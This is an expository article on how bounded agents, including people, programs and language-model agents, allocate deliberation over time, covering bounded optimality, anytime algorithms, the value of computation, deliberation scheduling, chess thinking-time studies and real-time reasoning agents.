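# How bounded agents spread deliberation over time

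## Why limited agents spread their thinking over time

A bounded agent is a person, an organisation or a machine whose computing speed, memory and time are limited enough to affect what it can work out. Deliberation is reasoning aimed at settling what to do or believe, and it takes up hours, attention or processor time that a bounded agent could have used elsewhere. Such an agent can think less and accept a rougher answer, or it can change when it thinks. It can start before a decision is due, put off part of the question, go on reasoning while it acts, or keep a conclusion and return to it later. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied parts of this subject, mostly under the name of bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited powers reason and how they ought to reason.

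### What bounds an agent

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. George Miller estimated the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items in 1956, and later work has lowered the figure to perhaps four, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. Grouping items into meaningful chunks stretches the limit without removing it. Attention has a similar limit, with people able to follow about five identical objects in a field of ten.

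Speed is a different kind of limit, because the work a problem requires can grow faster than any machine can keep up with. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who imagined someone trying to check that just 140 logically independent beliefs are consistent. The check would involve about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ cases and take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (That number is $2^{140}$, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false. The entry describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) The work of planning can grow just as quickly, because each further step ahead multiplies the possibilities. Finding the best action can mean searching an exponentially large tree, a demand that Russek and colleagues (2025) contrast with the strikingly small resources of the human brain.

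Deliberation time matters because the world keeps changing while an agent thinks. A short essay in the online magazine Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where the right decision is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* describes an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what would have been best ten minutes ago. Organisations face further limits. According to the review *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), the economist Roy Radner counted observation, computation, memory, communication and delay among the constraints on a decision maker. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes current AI agents' budgets of money, time and tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and argues that part of an agent's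 job is to decide how much of each to use in making decisions.

### An ideal with no clock in it

The standard theory of rational choice leaves all of this out. In this theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an option $P$ is $V(P) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ its utility. The formula has no term for the time it takes to find the probabilities or do the sum. Most versions of the theory also assume logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows everything that follows from what it believes.

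The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, illustrated the problem with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The digit follows from things the person knows, so complying fully with the theory would mean computing it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without paradox, and suspected it could not.

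The first of two common defences of the ideal is that it doesn't demand calculation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a person out walking could do millions of things at any moment, and that the principle of maximising expected utility does not require the walker to survey them. The principle specifies which acts are rational and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. This is correct, and it answers the objection that nobody could survey every option. But it doesn't help with the digit of π, where no instinct or habit will produce the right bet. In many environments, no method will produce the best act in time.

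The other defence of studying ideal agents compares them to frictionless planes, a simple case to start from before adding complications. Physicists do add friction later, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers treat results about ideal agents as final. The idealisation also leaves nothing to study about the timing of thought, because an agent that computes everything instantly has no reason to think on Monday rather than Tuesday.

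### Simon, Good, and Russell and Subramanian

Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that computing capacity constrains a choice just as an animal's top running speed does. Part of what a theorist calls the environment may therefore lie inside the organism. Simon proposed satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it. For example, a house seller who has settled on $15,000 as acceptable, and who must answer each offer before seeing the next, takes the first offer that reaches that price. Simon tried a related procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions. He needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, although sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about $10^{24}$ legal ones.

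More than twenty years later, Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described two ways to reach a decision with a real computer. One is to simplify the picture of the world until the best answer can be computed. The other is to keep a richer picture and accept a good enough answer that takes a reasonable amount of computation. Both reduce the amount of thinking, but neither specifies when to do it.

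The British statistician I. J. Good kept the language of maximisation but changed what the calculation includes. As Doyle (1997) summarises it in *Bounded Rationality*, Good's type I rationality is the ordinary ideal, while type II rationality means making ideal decisions while taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. A type II bettor faced with Savage's wager compares the prize with the cost of computing the digit, and guesses if the prize is smaller. This could lead to a regress, since working out whether to compute is itself a computation. Doyle thinks that an agent can organise such reasoning to avoid crippling circularity, though doing so may take substantial computation.

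*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the most careful account of the alternatives, distinguishing four standards. A game of chess against the clock illustrates each of them.

- **Perfect rationality.** The agent acts at every instant so as to maximise expected utility given what it has observed. A perfectly rational player makes the best move available, with its own clock taken into account, and never loses time finding it.
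- **Calculative rationality.** The agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began deliberating. A program that searches the game to the end will name the right move, but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, and will meanwhile have lost on time.
- **Metalevel rationality.** For each decision, the agent carries out the best combination of computation and action. For this one move, the player examines exactly those lines of play that lead to the best choice it could reach within the limit.
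- **Bounded optimality.** The agent runs the best program that its hardware can run. Among all the programs that fit in the memory of a given personal computer, at least one has the highest expected score under tournament rules, and a machine running that program is bounded-optimal.

Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's type II, and they think it seldom attainable, because choosing the ideal computation is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality avoids this by changing what the designer optimises. Write $L$ for the set of programs that a given machine can run, and $V(l)$ for the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine across the environments it may face. A program $l^*$ in $L$ is then bounded-optimal if no other program in the set does better:

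$$V(l^*) \geq V(l) \quad \text{for every } l \text{ in } L.$$

The comparison includes only programs that the machine can run, so some program always meets the standard. Often no program can meet the standard of perfect rationality, because none that runs on the machine can produce the ideal behaviour in time. This is also the better answer to the defence that the ideal concerns acts and not calculations, since the machine often cannot perform the ideal acts.

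Judging whole programs instead of single decisions also changes how an agent's use of time is evaluated. A standard that judges each decision separately takes earlier thinking as given and ignores time taken from later decisions. A standard that scores the program over its whole life can reward it for working ahead on a quiet day and penalize it for leaving too little time for the next problem. Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for this, but their proofs do not use it. They prove their results for episodic environments, in which each problem is separate and the agent's internal state resets after every action. Their example is a machine that reads addresses on letters, must route or reject each piece before the next arrives, and carries no reasoning over from one letter to the next.

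### Four decisions due on one day

Suppose four decisions are due on Tuesday. Each deserves four hours of thought, and the agent has eight working hours a day. If it does all its thinking on Tuesday, each decision gets two hours.

Now suppose the agent also has Monday free and works on all four decisions on both days, for sixteen hours in total. On Tuesday it spends half an hour per decision recalling where it left off, which leaves fourteen hours, or three and a half for each decision. Each decision gets 75 per cent more thought than it would with Tuesday alone, although the agent is no quicker or cleverer.

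Total work is the hours needed to give every decision enough thought, including any time lost to stopping and starting. Peak load is the most work that falls on a single day. Resumption overhead is the time an agent spends getting back to where it left off.

| Schedule | Total work | Peak load | Each decision gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four on Tuesday | 16 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours |
| Each decision split across both days | 18 hours | 9 hours | 3.5 hours |
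| Two whole decisions on each day | 16 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

Splitting increases the total work from sixteen hours to eighteen, but it still helps because the constraint was the peak workload. The last row shows that the extra work comes from stopping partway through a decision. An agent that can finish two of the decisions on Monday still gains from using that day and avoids the extra work entirely, but it makes those two decisions a day early, before it has seen whatever arrives overnight.

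More generally, suppose an agent has $n$ decisions to make, $C$ working hours a day, $d$ days, and an overhead of $h$ hours per decision each time it resumes. If it splits every decision evenly across the days, it can deliberate for $dC/n - (d-1)h$ hours on each one. An extra day therefore adds deliberation time whenever $h$ is less than $C/n$, which is two hours in this case. If the overhead were two and a quarter hours, the agent would do better to skip Monday and do all its deliberation in a single day. With the original overhead of half an hour, a third day would allow five hours per decision, more than any of the decisions warrants.

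The arithmetic assumes that the agent was idle on Monday. If it already had four decisions to make that day, spreading the work would only shift the shortage of time from one day to another. The arithmetic also counts hours, not the quality of decisions. How much the extra ninety minutes improve a decision depends on the value of computation, which is the expected improvement from further reasoning minus the value of the time and effort it uses.

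The half hour is also an assumption, though we have good reason to expect some loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1932 experiment in which Frederic Bartlett had British subjects retell a Native Canadian story at longer and longer intervals. The retellings got shorter and lost detail, and many subjects also altered the story, for example by turning canoes into boats. Someone returning to a half-finished decision may therefore have to check what they remember as well as recover what they have forgotten. A program can lose almost nothing if it saves its complete state and nothing relevant has changed, but it can also lose everything. Foster warns that terminating an AI agent may throw away learned strategies, knowledge of the context and plans in progress, and calls for ways to save and move that state.

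Cramming has another drawback that the table doesn't show, because it covers only an agent that divides its short day sensibly. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tests language models on something close to the Tuesday problem. Each contest has six problems that need different amounts of work and share one budget. There are fifty contests each in olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. The benchmark records how many of the problems a model does real work on, and separately how often it changes strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. Across six leading models, broad coverage did not ensure good allocation. A model can work on every problem and still divide its budget badly, much as a person might give two hours to each of four decisions when one of them needed five.

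### Four ways of moving thought

An agent can think before a question comes up, like a driver who learns the side roads before the main road closes. It can also think while acting. In *Finding the Time to Think*, a game-playing agent chooses how many time steps to plan for and lets a fast reflex policy make its moves until the plan is ready. An agent can postpone a question until it is less busy or better informed, or act on a first answer and reconsider the question later.

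Human institutions do much the same when they choose rules. Cass Sunstein's *Decisions about Decisions* sorts strategies for making decisions easier by when the effort falls. Some take a lot of effort beforehand and little at the moment of decision. Others take little effort at both points, and some save effort by handing the work to somebody else. A firm that spends a month writing a refund policy, and then settles each complaint in a minute, has shifted its thinking to before any customer complains.

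### What more time cannot buy

More time to think does not supply missing facts. Simon's 1955 model treats gathering information as a separate step that uses resources and narrows the outcomes each option might lead to. The house seller can think all weekend and still not know what Monday's buyer will offer. Waiting until Monday would help because the seller would then learn the offer, however little the weekend's thinking contributed. Agents who spread out their deliberation are often also waiting for news, so it is easy to confuse the benefits of the two.

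More time also cannot make up for a method the agent lacks. Russell and Subramanian prove that if an agent has a fixed stock of decision procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality, and faces a known deadline, its best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. An example elsewhere in their paper uses three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of two, five and seven seconds. With these procedures, moving the deadline from five seconds to six gains nothing. Moving it to seven raises the quality from 0.5 to 0.7, and further time does not improve it.

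The same steps can appear in the Tuesday problem. If the agent's only methods are a quick review that takes two hours and a full analysis that takes four, spending three and a half hours on each decision is no better than spending two. To benefit from the extra time, the agent would need something like an anytime algorithm, which it can interrupt at any moment and which tends to give better answers the longer it runs.

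## How long to think before acting

An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready, so the agent running it has to choose when to stop. Dean and Boddy named these algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). They describe a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A method with a fixed running time would leave spare time unused when objects are far apart and fail to produce an answer when they arrive close together.

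Dean and Boddy require that the algorithm's answers improve with time and that the agent can suspend and resume it with negligible overhead. Many ordinary methods qualify. For example, a program planning a delivery round can start with any route that visits every address and keep making changes that shorten it, so the driver has a route to follow whenever they have to leave.

### Performance profiles and a stopping time

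A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Designers usually build one by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answers after different running times.

Suppose that the expected quality after $t$ minutes of thought is $q(t) = 100(1 - e^{-t/10})$, which rises from zero towards 100, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose also that each minute of thought subtracts 2 from the value of the result, in the same units as quality. The agent should keep thinking as long as another minute adds more than 2 to the quality. The slope of $q$ is $10e^{-t/10}$, which falls to 2 at $t = 10\ln 5$, or about 16 minutes. If each minute subtracts 5 instead, the best stopping time is $10\ln 2$, or about 7 minutes.

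| Minutes of thought | Expected quality | Net value at a cost of 2 | Net value at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 50.3 | 36.3 | 15.3 |
| 16 | 79.8 | 47.8 | −0.2 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 35.0 | −55.0 |

With the lower time penalty, the agent should act on an answer of quality 80, even though it could get 95 by thinking for half an hour. With the higher penalty, it should settle for 50, and thinking for sixteen minutes would leave it slightly worse off than not thinking. If the penalty is 10 or more per minute, it should not start thinking.

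### The value of one more step

A profile is an average over many problems. Partway through a particular problem, an agent often has information that the average doesn't include, such as that one option is already far ahead. It can then ask what the next piece of reasoning is worth. *Selecting Computations* (2014) calls this the metalevel decision problem, in contrast to the object-level problem of choosing an action. The paper traces the idea of solving it with decision theory to Matheson's 1968 work, which borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information.

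The standard formula comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, and Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set it out step by step. Let $\alpha$ be the action the agent would take now, and let $\alpha_S$ be the action it would take after a computation $S$. The value of the computation is

$$V(S) = E\big[U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\big] - TC(|S|),$$

where $U$ is the utility of an action as the agent would estimate it after the computation, $|S|$ is how long the computation takes, and $TC$ is the cost of that much delay. The expectation is there because the agent doesn't yet know how the computation will come out.

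Suppose an agent estimates that option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8. An hour of analysis would reduce its payoff by 1, leave its estimate of A unchanged, and move its estimate of B to either 14 or 2 with equal probability. Half the time the agent would switch to B and gain 4, so the expected gain is 2, or a net gain of 1. If the analysis could only move the estimate of B to 9 or 7, the agent would choose A either way, and the hour would have a net value of −1 however much the agent learned about B.

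Schut and Wooldridge illustrate the formula with a chief executive who leans towards an unpopular policy but could spend a week running a simulation before deciding. The simulation is worth running only if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the loss from a week's delay. Ideally, the agent keeps running whichever computation has the highest expected net value, and acts once no computation has a positive expected net value.

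The same formula is relevant to programs that choose moves by simulating many random continuations of a game. One popular method, UCT, decides which move to simulate next using rules for bandit problems, in which a gambler picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Selecting Computations* argues that choosing what to simulate is not a bandit problem. A gambler has reason to avoid poor machines because every pull wins or loses money, whereas a simulated loss only takes time, and only the quality of the move the program finally plays matters.

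### When no single step pays

A computation can be useful even if it settles nothing by itself, because later computations may build on it. To value it exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. Russell and Wefald avoided this by having their agent look only one step ahead and value each step as though it had to act immediately afterwards. Under this myopic rule, the agent stops deliberating when no single further step is worth the time it takes.

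The myopic rule can stop an agent much too early. Suppose a firm's current supplier is worth 12 to it. A new supplier would be worth 30 if its pricing terms and safety record are both sound, and −10 otherwise. Each has an independent 50% chance of being sound, and the firm can check each by reading one document at a cost of 1. The new supplier's expected value is therefore zero. If the firm checks one and finds it sound, that value rises to 10, which is still below 12, so reading only one document can't change the firm's choice. Reading either document alone has a net value of −1, and a firm following the myopic rule reads neither. But if it reads both, it has a one in four chance of gaining 18 by switching, which is an expected gain of 4.5 for a cost of 2. If it reads the second document only when the first check comes back sound, the expected cost falls to 1.5.

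To repair the rule, an agent could value bundles of steps as well as single ones, but twenty possible steps make more than a million bundles, and the agent would soon spend more time valuing computations than doing them. The simple rule can also do well in practice. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald conceded that the assumption behind it is untenable in general, but still built it into a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

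### Several decisions and one processor

When an agent has several decisions pending, another reason to stop thinking about one is to leave time for the others. Dean and Boddy called the problem of dividing time among decisions "deliberation scheduling". Their solution, which they developed further in later papers, works backwards from the last deadline.

Suppose an agent has a bid due in 10 minutes and a report due in 20. Thinking about the bid adds 6 points a minute for the first 4 minutes and 1 point a minute after that. Thinking about the report adds 4 points a minute for the first 12 minutes and half a point a minute after that. The scheduler gives the last 10 minutes to the report, since the bid is due before then. It then gives each of the first 10 minutes to whichever task gains more from it. The bid gets 4 minutes at 6 points, the report gets 2 more minutes at 4 points, and the bid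 gets the remaining 4 minutes at 1 point. Finally, the scheduler orders the work by deadline, with 8 minutes on the bid followed by 12 on the report, for a total of 76 points.

An agent that works forwards and always picks whichever task is improving fastest gets only 74. It leaves the bid after 4 minutes to work on the report, finishes the productive part of the report at minute 16, and by then can no longer return to the bid. An agent that spends ten minutes on each gets 70.

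According to Schut and Wooldridge, Boddy and Dean proved that their procedure gives the best possible total. The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that each profile keeps getting flatter over time. It also assumes that the value of one response doesn't depend on the others. Dean and Boddy's original analysis further assumes that switching between problems takes almost no time. This is reasonable for a computer process but not for the person in the Tuesday example, who needs half an hour to pick up each decision again.

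Sometimes an agent needs only one plan to work, and each candidate plan expires at its own time. The agent then aims to maximise the chance that at least one plan is ready in time. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, in *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, give the example of a traveller who could reach the airport by taxi or bus. Planning the bus journey is useful only if the traveller finishes planning before the bus leaves. If two partial plans each need another five minutes of computation and both expire in six, the planner should put all its effort into one, because if it divided the time equally, neither would be ready in time.

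Revising the schedule along the way can also help. In one of their examples with three candidate plans, the best fixed schedule succeeds with probability 0.75, while a schedule that changes course when the first candidate fails early succeeds with probability 0.755. The gain is tiny in this case, and they leave open whether fixed schedules are always nearly as good as flexible ones.

### Why choosing what to think about is hard

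Without diminishing returns, scheduling gets much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default route for each city and can save money by improving them. With five hours of computing, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours it can save 4, but only by spending all six on the third city. Because the extra hour changes the whole allocation, the company can't follow the five-hour schedule and then decide how to use the hour left over.

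Dividing time among algorithms is hard when their performance profiles stay flat before they rise. Algorithms often have a set-up phase that brings no improvement, and some improve again after a plateau when they switch to a different kind of search. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that allocating time across such profiles is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof translates the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items to pack within a weight limit, into a scheduling problem. Each item becomes a profile that stays at zero for as many steps as the item weighs and then climbs to the item's value. Choosing which profiles to run past their flat stretch is then equivalent to choosing which items to pack.

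Conitzer and Sandholm note that the problem is only weakly hard, meaning that the difficulty comes from very large numbers. The newspaper company could divide its five hours into 300 minutes and fill in a table, city by city, of the best result for each number of minutes. This takes roughly 270,000 simple operations, which a computer can do easily.

Uncertainty about what thinking will reveal is more troublesome. In another of their examples, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not at all.

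| Option | Chance of metal | Utility if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Site B, silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Site C, copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not dig | – | 1 (certain) | – |

Digging and finding nothing has a utility of zero. The tests at B and C are perfectly reliable, and the one at A is right 14 times in 15. With five units of time, the robot should test B first, then A if it finds silver and C if it does not. Using those figures, this policy is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without tests. The order matters because the choice of the next test depends on the last result. The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the number of sites.

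Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing even the first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, when the agent can test each option only once and the final values can only be −1, 0 or 1. A third problem, choosing a limited number of tests to work out what state the world is in, is PSPACE-hard in general, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Shperberg and colleagues found that their own problem is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known, but they found a fast exact method by assuming a form of diminishing returns. These results concern worst cases and exact answers, so they do not rule out rules that usually work well, like the one in the Othello program.

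### The regress, and how far the reply to it works

Good's type II rationality takes into account the time and effort spent on deliberation, which may lead to a regress. Estimating that time and effort is itself work, so the agent should presumably take it into account too, then the work of deciding how much estimating to do, and so on. If the agent must answer each of these questions before starting on the one below, it never begins to deliberate.

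Researchers have mostly stopped the regress at an arbitrary level. Dean and Boddy, for instance, leave the time spent on scheduling out of their calculations, because their method is quick and the number of pending events is usually small. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't justify stopping at that level. Russell and Subramanian argue that an agent aiming for the best possible deliberation on a single decision cannot justify settling for a worse one. They propose optimising the fixed program that produces all of the agent's deliberations, which is the standard of bounded optimality. They compare this to Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students. The department settles on a procedure rather than working out from first principles how long to spend on each application, and the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

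The reply ends the regress for the agent that runs the program. A chess program that gives each move a fortieth of its remaining time simply applies that rule, without needing to decide whether to. The designer spends time finding a good rule but can recover that time over many uses. A rule that takes eight hours to work out and saves two minutes per decision makes up the time after 240 decisions. The hardness proofs don't count against the reply either, since the best program a machine can run need not solve every allocation problem exactly.

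The reply is weaker as advice. A best program exists, but its designer still has to find it, and the designer is a bounded agent who must decide how long to look. The regress therefore returns at the design stage, though it is less urgent there because designers usually have more time than their machines and can test a rule before relying on it. The reply gives almost no help with one-off decisions. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge in a note that if the program is for a single decision in a single situation, their standard coincides with Good's type II rationality, and the difficulty they found in it returns. Someone deciding whether to emigrate could borrow a rule that works for large decisions in general, but would then have to judge whether this decision is like the others. So the reply shows that an agent can be rational about its thinking time without an endless series of prior decisions,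 but the quality of its rule depends on how much experience went into making it and how closely new problems resemble the old ones.

### What chess players do with their time

Chess is a good way to test whether people have such rules, because the clock records how long they think and a computer can estimate the value of that thinking. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. For each position, they ran the chess engine Stockfish twice, once looking one move ahead and once searching to a depth of 15. They measured the benefit of computation as the difference in winning chances between the deep search's best move and the shallow search's best move, using the deep search to evaluate both.

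Players thought longer when the benefit was higher, under all eleven time limits. In games where each player had ten minutes, the average move took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit a little more closely.

A player cannot know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and a deeper search could easily change their order. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players even spent longer on positions where the obvious move was best, if they had good reason to doubt it. The value of computation justifies this extra thinking because it depends on what the agent could expect beforehand rather than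 on the outcome.

Russek and colleagues also measured directly how much using time reduces a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players in similar positions went on to win with more or less time on the clock. The reduction grew faster than the length of the think, and it was larger when the player had less time left. Under these conditions, an agent should think longer as the benefit of thinking rises, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the players' average times followed this pattern. The fit was looser within a game, where players adjusted to their remaining time less than they would have under the calculated policy. The time limit they had started with also affected their speed, even when the remaining time, the position and the benefit were the same. The researchers suggest that players may store a typical thinking time for each kind of position in each format. If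 so, they are using something like a standing program, which gets the averages right without a new calculation for every move.

The study is observational, so the link between thinking time and the benefit of computation might have another cause. People generally take longer over choices that are harder or offer more options, and deeper search may also help more with those choices. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that it doesn't explain the effects of the time limits.

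Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, avoided part of the problem by comparing moves made from the same position. They chose two positions that came up often in games from 2022 and 2023. Further thought had no benefit in one (12,384 moves) and a benefit of about 0.15 in the other (12,786 moves). Players with longer time limits thought for longer in both, but the increase was much steeper where thought could help. Move quality improved only there, rising at first and then levelling off, much as a performance profile does. Weaker players gained the most from extra time, because stronger players already found good moves in the fastest games. Two positions are a small sample, however, and players choose their own time limits, so those in the slow games may differ from those in the fast ones.

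More planning does not always produce better play. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simpler game, four-in-a-row, in which players had different time limits for each move. Players with more time planned further ahead but did not play better, possibly because they also overlooked more.

### Reasoning models and overthinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers, and it faces the same stopping problem on every query. Its deliberation is measured in test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on a query after receiving it, rather than in minutes. When to stop usually depends on tendencies the model learned in training, not on a calculation of the value of each further step. The model too therefore runs a program fixed in advance, and how well it chooses when to stop depends on how well those learned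 tendencies suit the question.

Overthinking is continuing to reason when the benefit no longer justifies the time and computation. On an easy question, a model may reach the right answer early and then go on checking it or trying other methods. If it has the answer after 200 tokens and writes another 1,800, it wastes nine-tenths of its computation. A long chain of reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer, in which case its performance profile slopes downwards, unlike that of an anytime algorithm. Scores on final answers can reveal reasoning that makes answers worse, but not reasoning that merely wastes computation. To detect the waste, a tester has to interrupt the model at several points, record the answer it would give at each, and compare where the answers stop improving with where the model stops by itself.

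When a model has one budget for several problems, as in the *$R^3$-Bench* contests, effort wasted on an easy problem leaves less computation for a hard one. With diminishing returns and a single deadline, the best division is one where an additional token would help about equally on every unfinished problem. To approximate this, a model has to estimate how much it would gain from more work on each problem, which is a different skill from solving them.

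## Thinking and acting at the same time

An agent that uses a stopping rule weighs delay against a better answer. In a real-time environment, which keeps changing while the agent reasons, delay can also make the answer wrong.

Suppose an agent can find a move that is right 70% of the time after two seconds of thought, or 90% of the time after ten. Each second, there is a 5% chance that something spoils the move. The quick move then succeeds with probability $0.7 \times 0.95^2$, or about 0.63, and the careful one with probability $0.9 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.54. If the chance is only 1% a second, the careful move is better, with a success probability of about 0.81 compared with 0.69. So the right amount of thought depends on how fast the relevant part of the world changes, which a performance profile doesn't capture if it is measured on problems that stay fixed while the agent thinks.

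### Two loops

Most tests of language-model agents leave it out too. A language-model agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly observes, reasons and acts, usually through software tools. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, set out the usual loop, which they call synchronous, beside a real-time one. The synchronous loop has three steps:

1. The agent receives the current state of the environment.
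2. The agent reasons for as long as it needs and chooses an action, while the environment stays frozen.
3. The environment applies the action to the state the agent saw, then moves to the next state.

The real-time loop runs on a clock:

1. The agent receives the current state and starts to reason.
2. The environment waits for a fixed update interval and no longer.
3. If the agent has an action ready, the environment applies it. Otherwise the environment applies an empty action.
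4. The environment moves to the next state either way, even if the agent is still reasoning about the old one.

With a long enough interval, the real-time loop works like the synchronous one. Shortening the interval increases the time pressure on the agent. Experimenters often measure the interval in tokens instead of seconds so that their results don't depend on the hardware.

An agent in the real-time loop can fail by not acting in time, like a frog that is hit by a car while still planning its route across the road. It can also reason from an observation that no longer holds, which is called the stale-state problem. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *The World Won't Wait*, using the game Snake, where the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. Turning left was safe when the model observed the game, but the model took 824 milliseconds to choose that move. By then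 the snake had moved down, and the left turn led it into a fatal decoy. Pan and colleagues measure an action's age from the observation it was based on to the moment it takes effect. This can be longer than the response time, because a finished answer may still have to wait for the next tick of the game.

### A planner and an executor side by side

In *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) studied a robot that has to reach a destination in a building but whose movements sometimes fail. The robot follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in. Finding the best policy for the whole building takes too long, so the planner works on a subset of states called an envelope. The envelope might contain one path to the goal and the places where the robot is most likely to stray from it. Outside the envelope,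 the robot falls back on reflexes, such as staying where it is.

In precursor deliberation, the robot does all its planning before it moves. In recurrent deliberation, a deliberation module and an execution module run in parallel. Every $n$ clock ticks, the deliberation module sends the execution module the policy it has just computed, receives the robot's current state, and starts on the next policy. The execution module follows the latest policy it has received.

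This arrangement keeps the robot moving, but each new policy comes from an observation that is already $n$ ticks old. The planner therefore has to plan for where the robot will probably be. Suppose the robot is in state $x$ and following policy $\pi$, and the planner needs $k$ steps to produce a new policy $\pi'$. If each step costs 1 and the robot can't reach the goal while the planner is working, the value of switching to $\pi'$ when it is ready is

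$$-k + \sum_{x'} \delta_k(x, \pi, x')\,V_{\pi'}(x').$$

Here $\delta_k(x, \pi, x')$ is the probability that the robot will be in state $x'$ after $k$ steps, and $V_{\pi'}(x')$ is minus the expected number of further steps from there. (The original formula also discounts later steps.) A policy that would be excellent from $x$ is useless if the robot will have left the policy's envelope by the time the planner delivers it. The planner can also drop states that the robot has already passed and is unlikely to revisit.

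Dean and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot with 5,688 possible states, over 25 pairs of starting points and destinations. A planner that sent nothing until it had found the best policy for the whole building needed 246 steps on average. Sending the current policy after each round of improvement cut this to 87. The envelope planner, which used a table of past results to choose how to spend its time, needed 71. Most of the saving came from sending policies before they were finished. The envelope planner's further gain was statistically significant, but the researchers called it small, and the program still had bugs.

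### A fast model reading a slow model's notes

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar division of labour to language models. Its test, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, has three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if hit by a car. In Snake, apples disappear after a while, and chasing the nearest one can trap the growing snake. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner who follows a separate script. If no move arrives in time, the game uses a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

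The first comparison was between two simple designs, a reactive agent and a planning agent. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and moves at every step. The planning agent uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which may think across many steps before producing a list of moves.

AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 reasons without interruption from the state it was given at the start. Near the end of each step, V3 receives the latest state and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses a move. V3's instructions describe R1's text as guidance that may be out of date. Dean's executor had to wait for a policy it could run, but V3 can use unfinished reasoning. In one game of Snake, R1 worked out that eating the nearest apple would lead to a collision, but when it played alone it hit a wall because the snake had moved on while it was reasoning. V3 alone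 went for the apple and was trapped. With R1's reasoning, V3 headed for a safer apple.

The table gives scores at medium difficulty, averaged over the three games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokens per game step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
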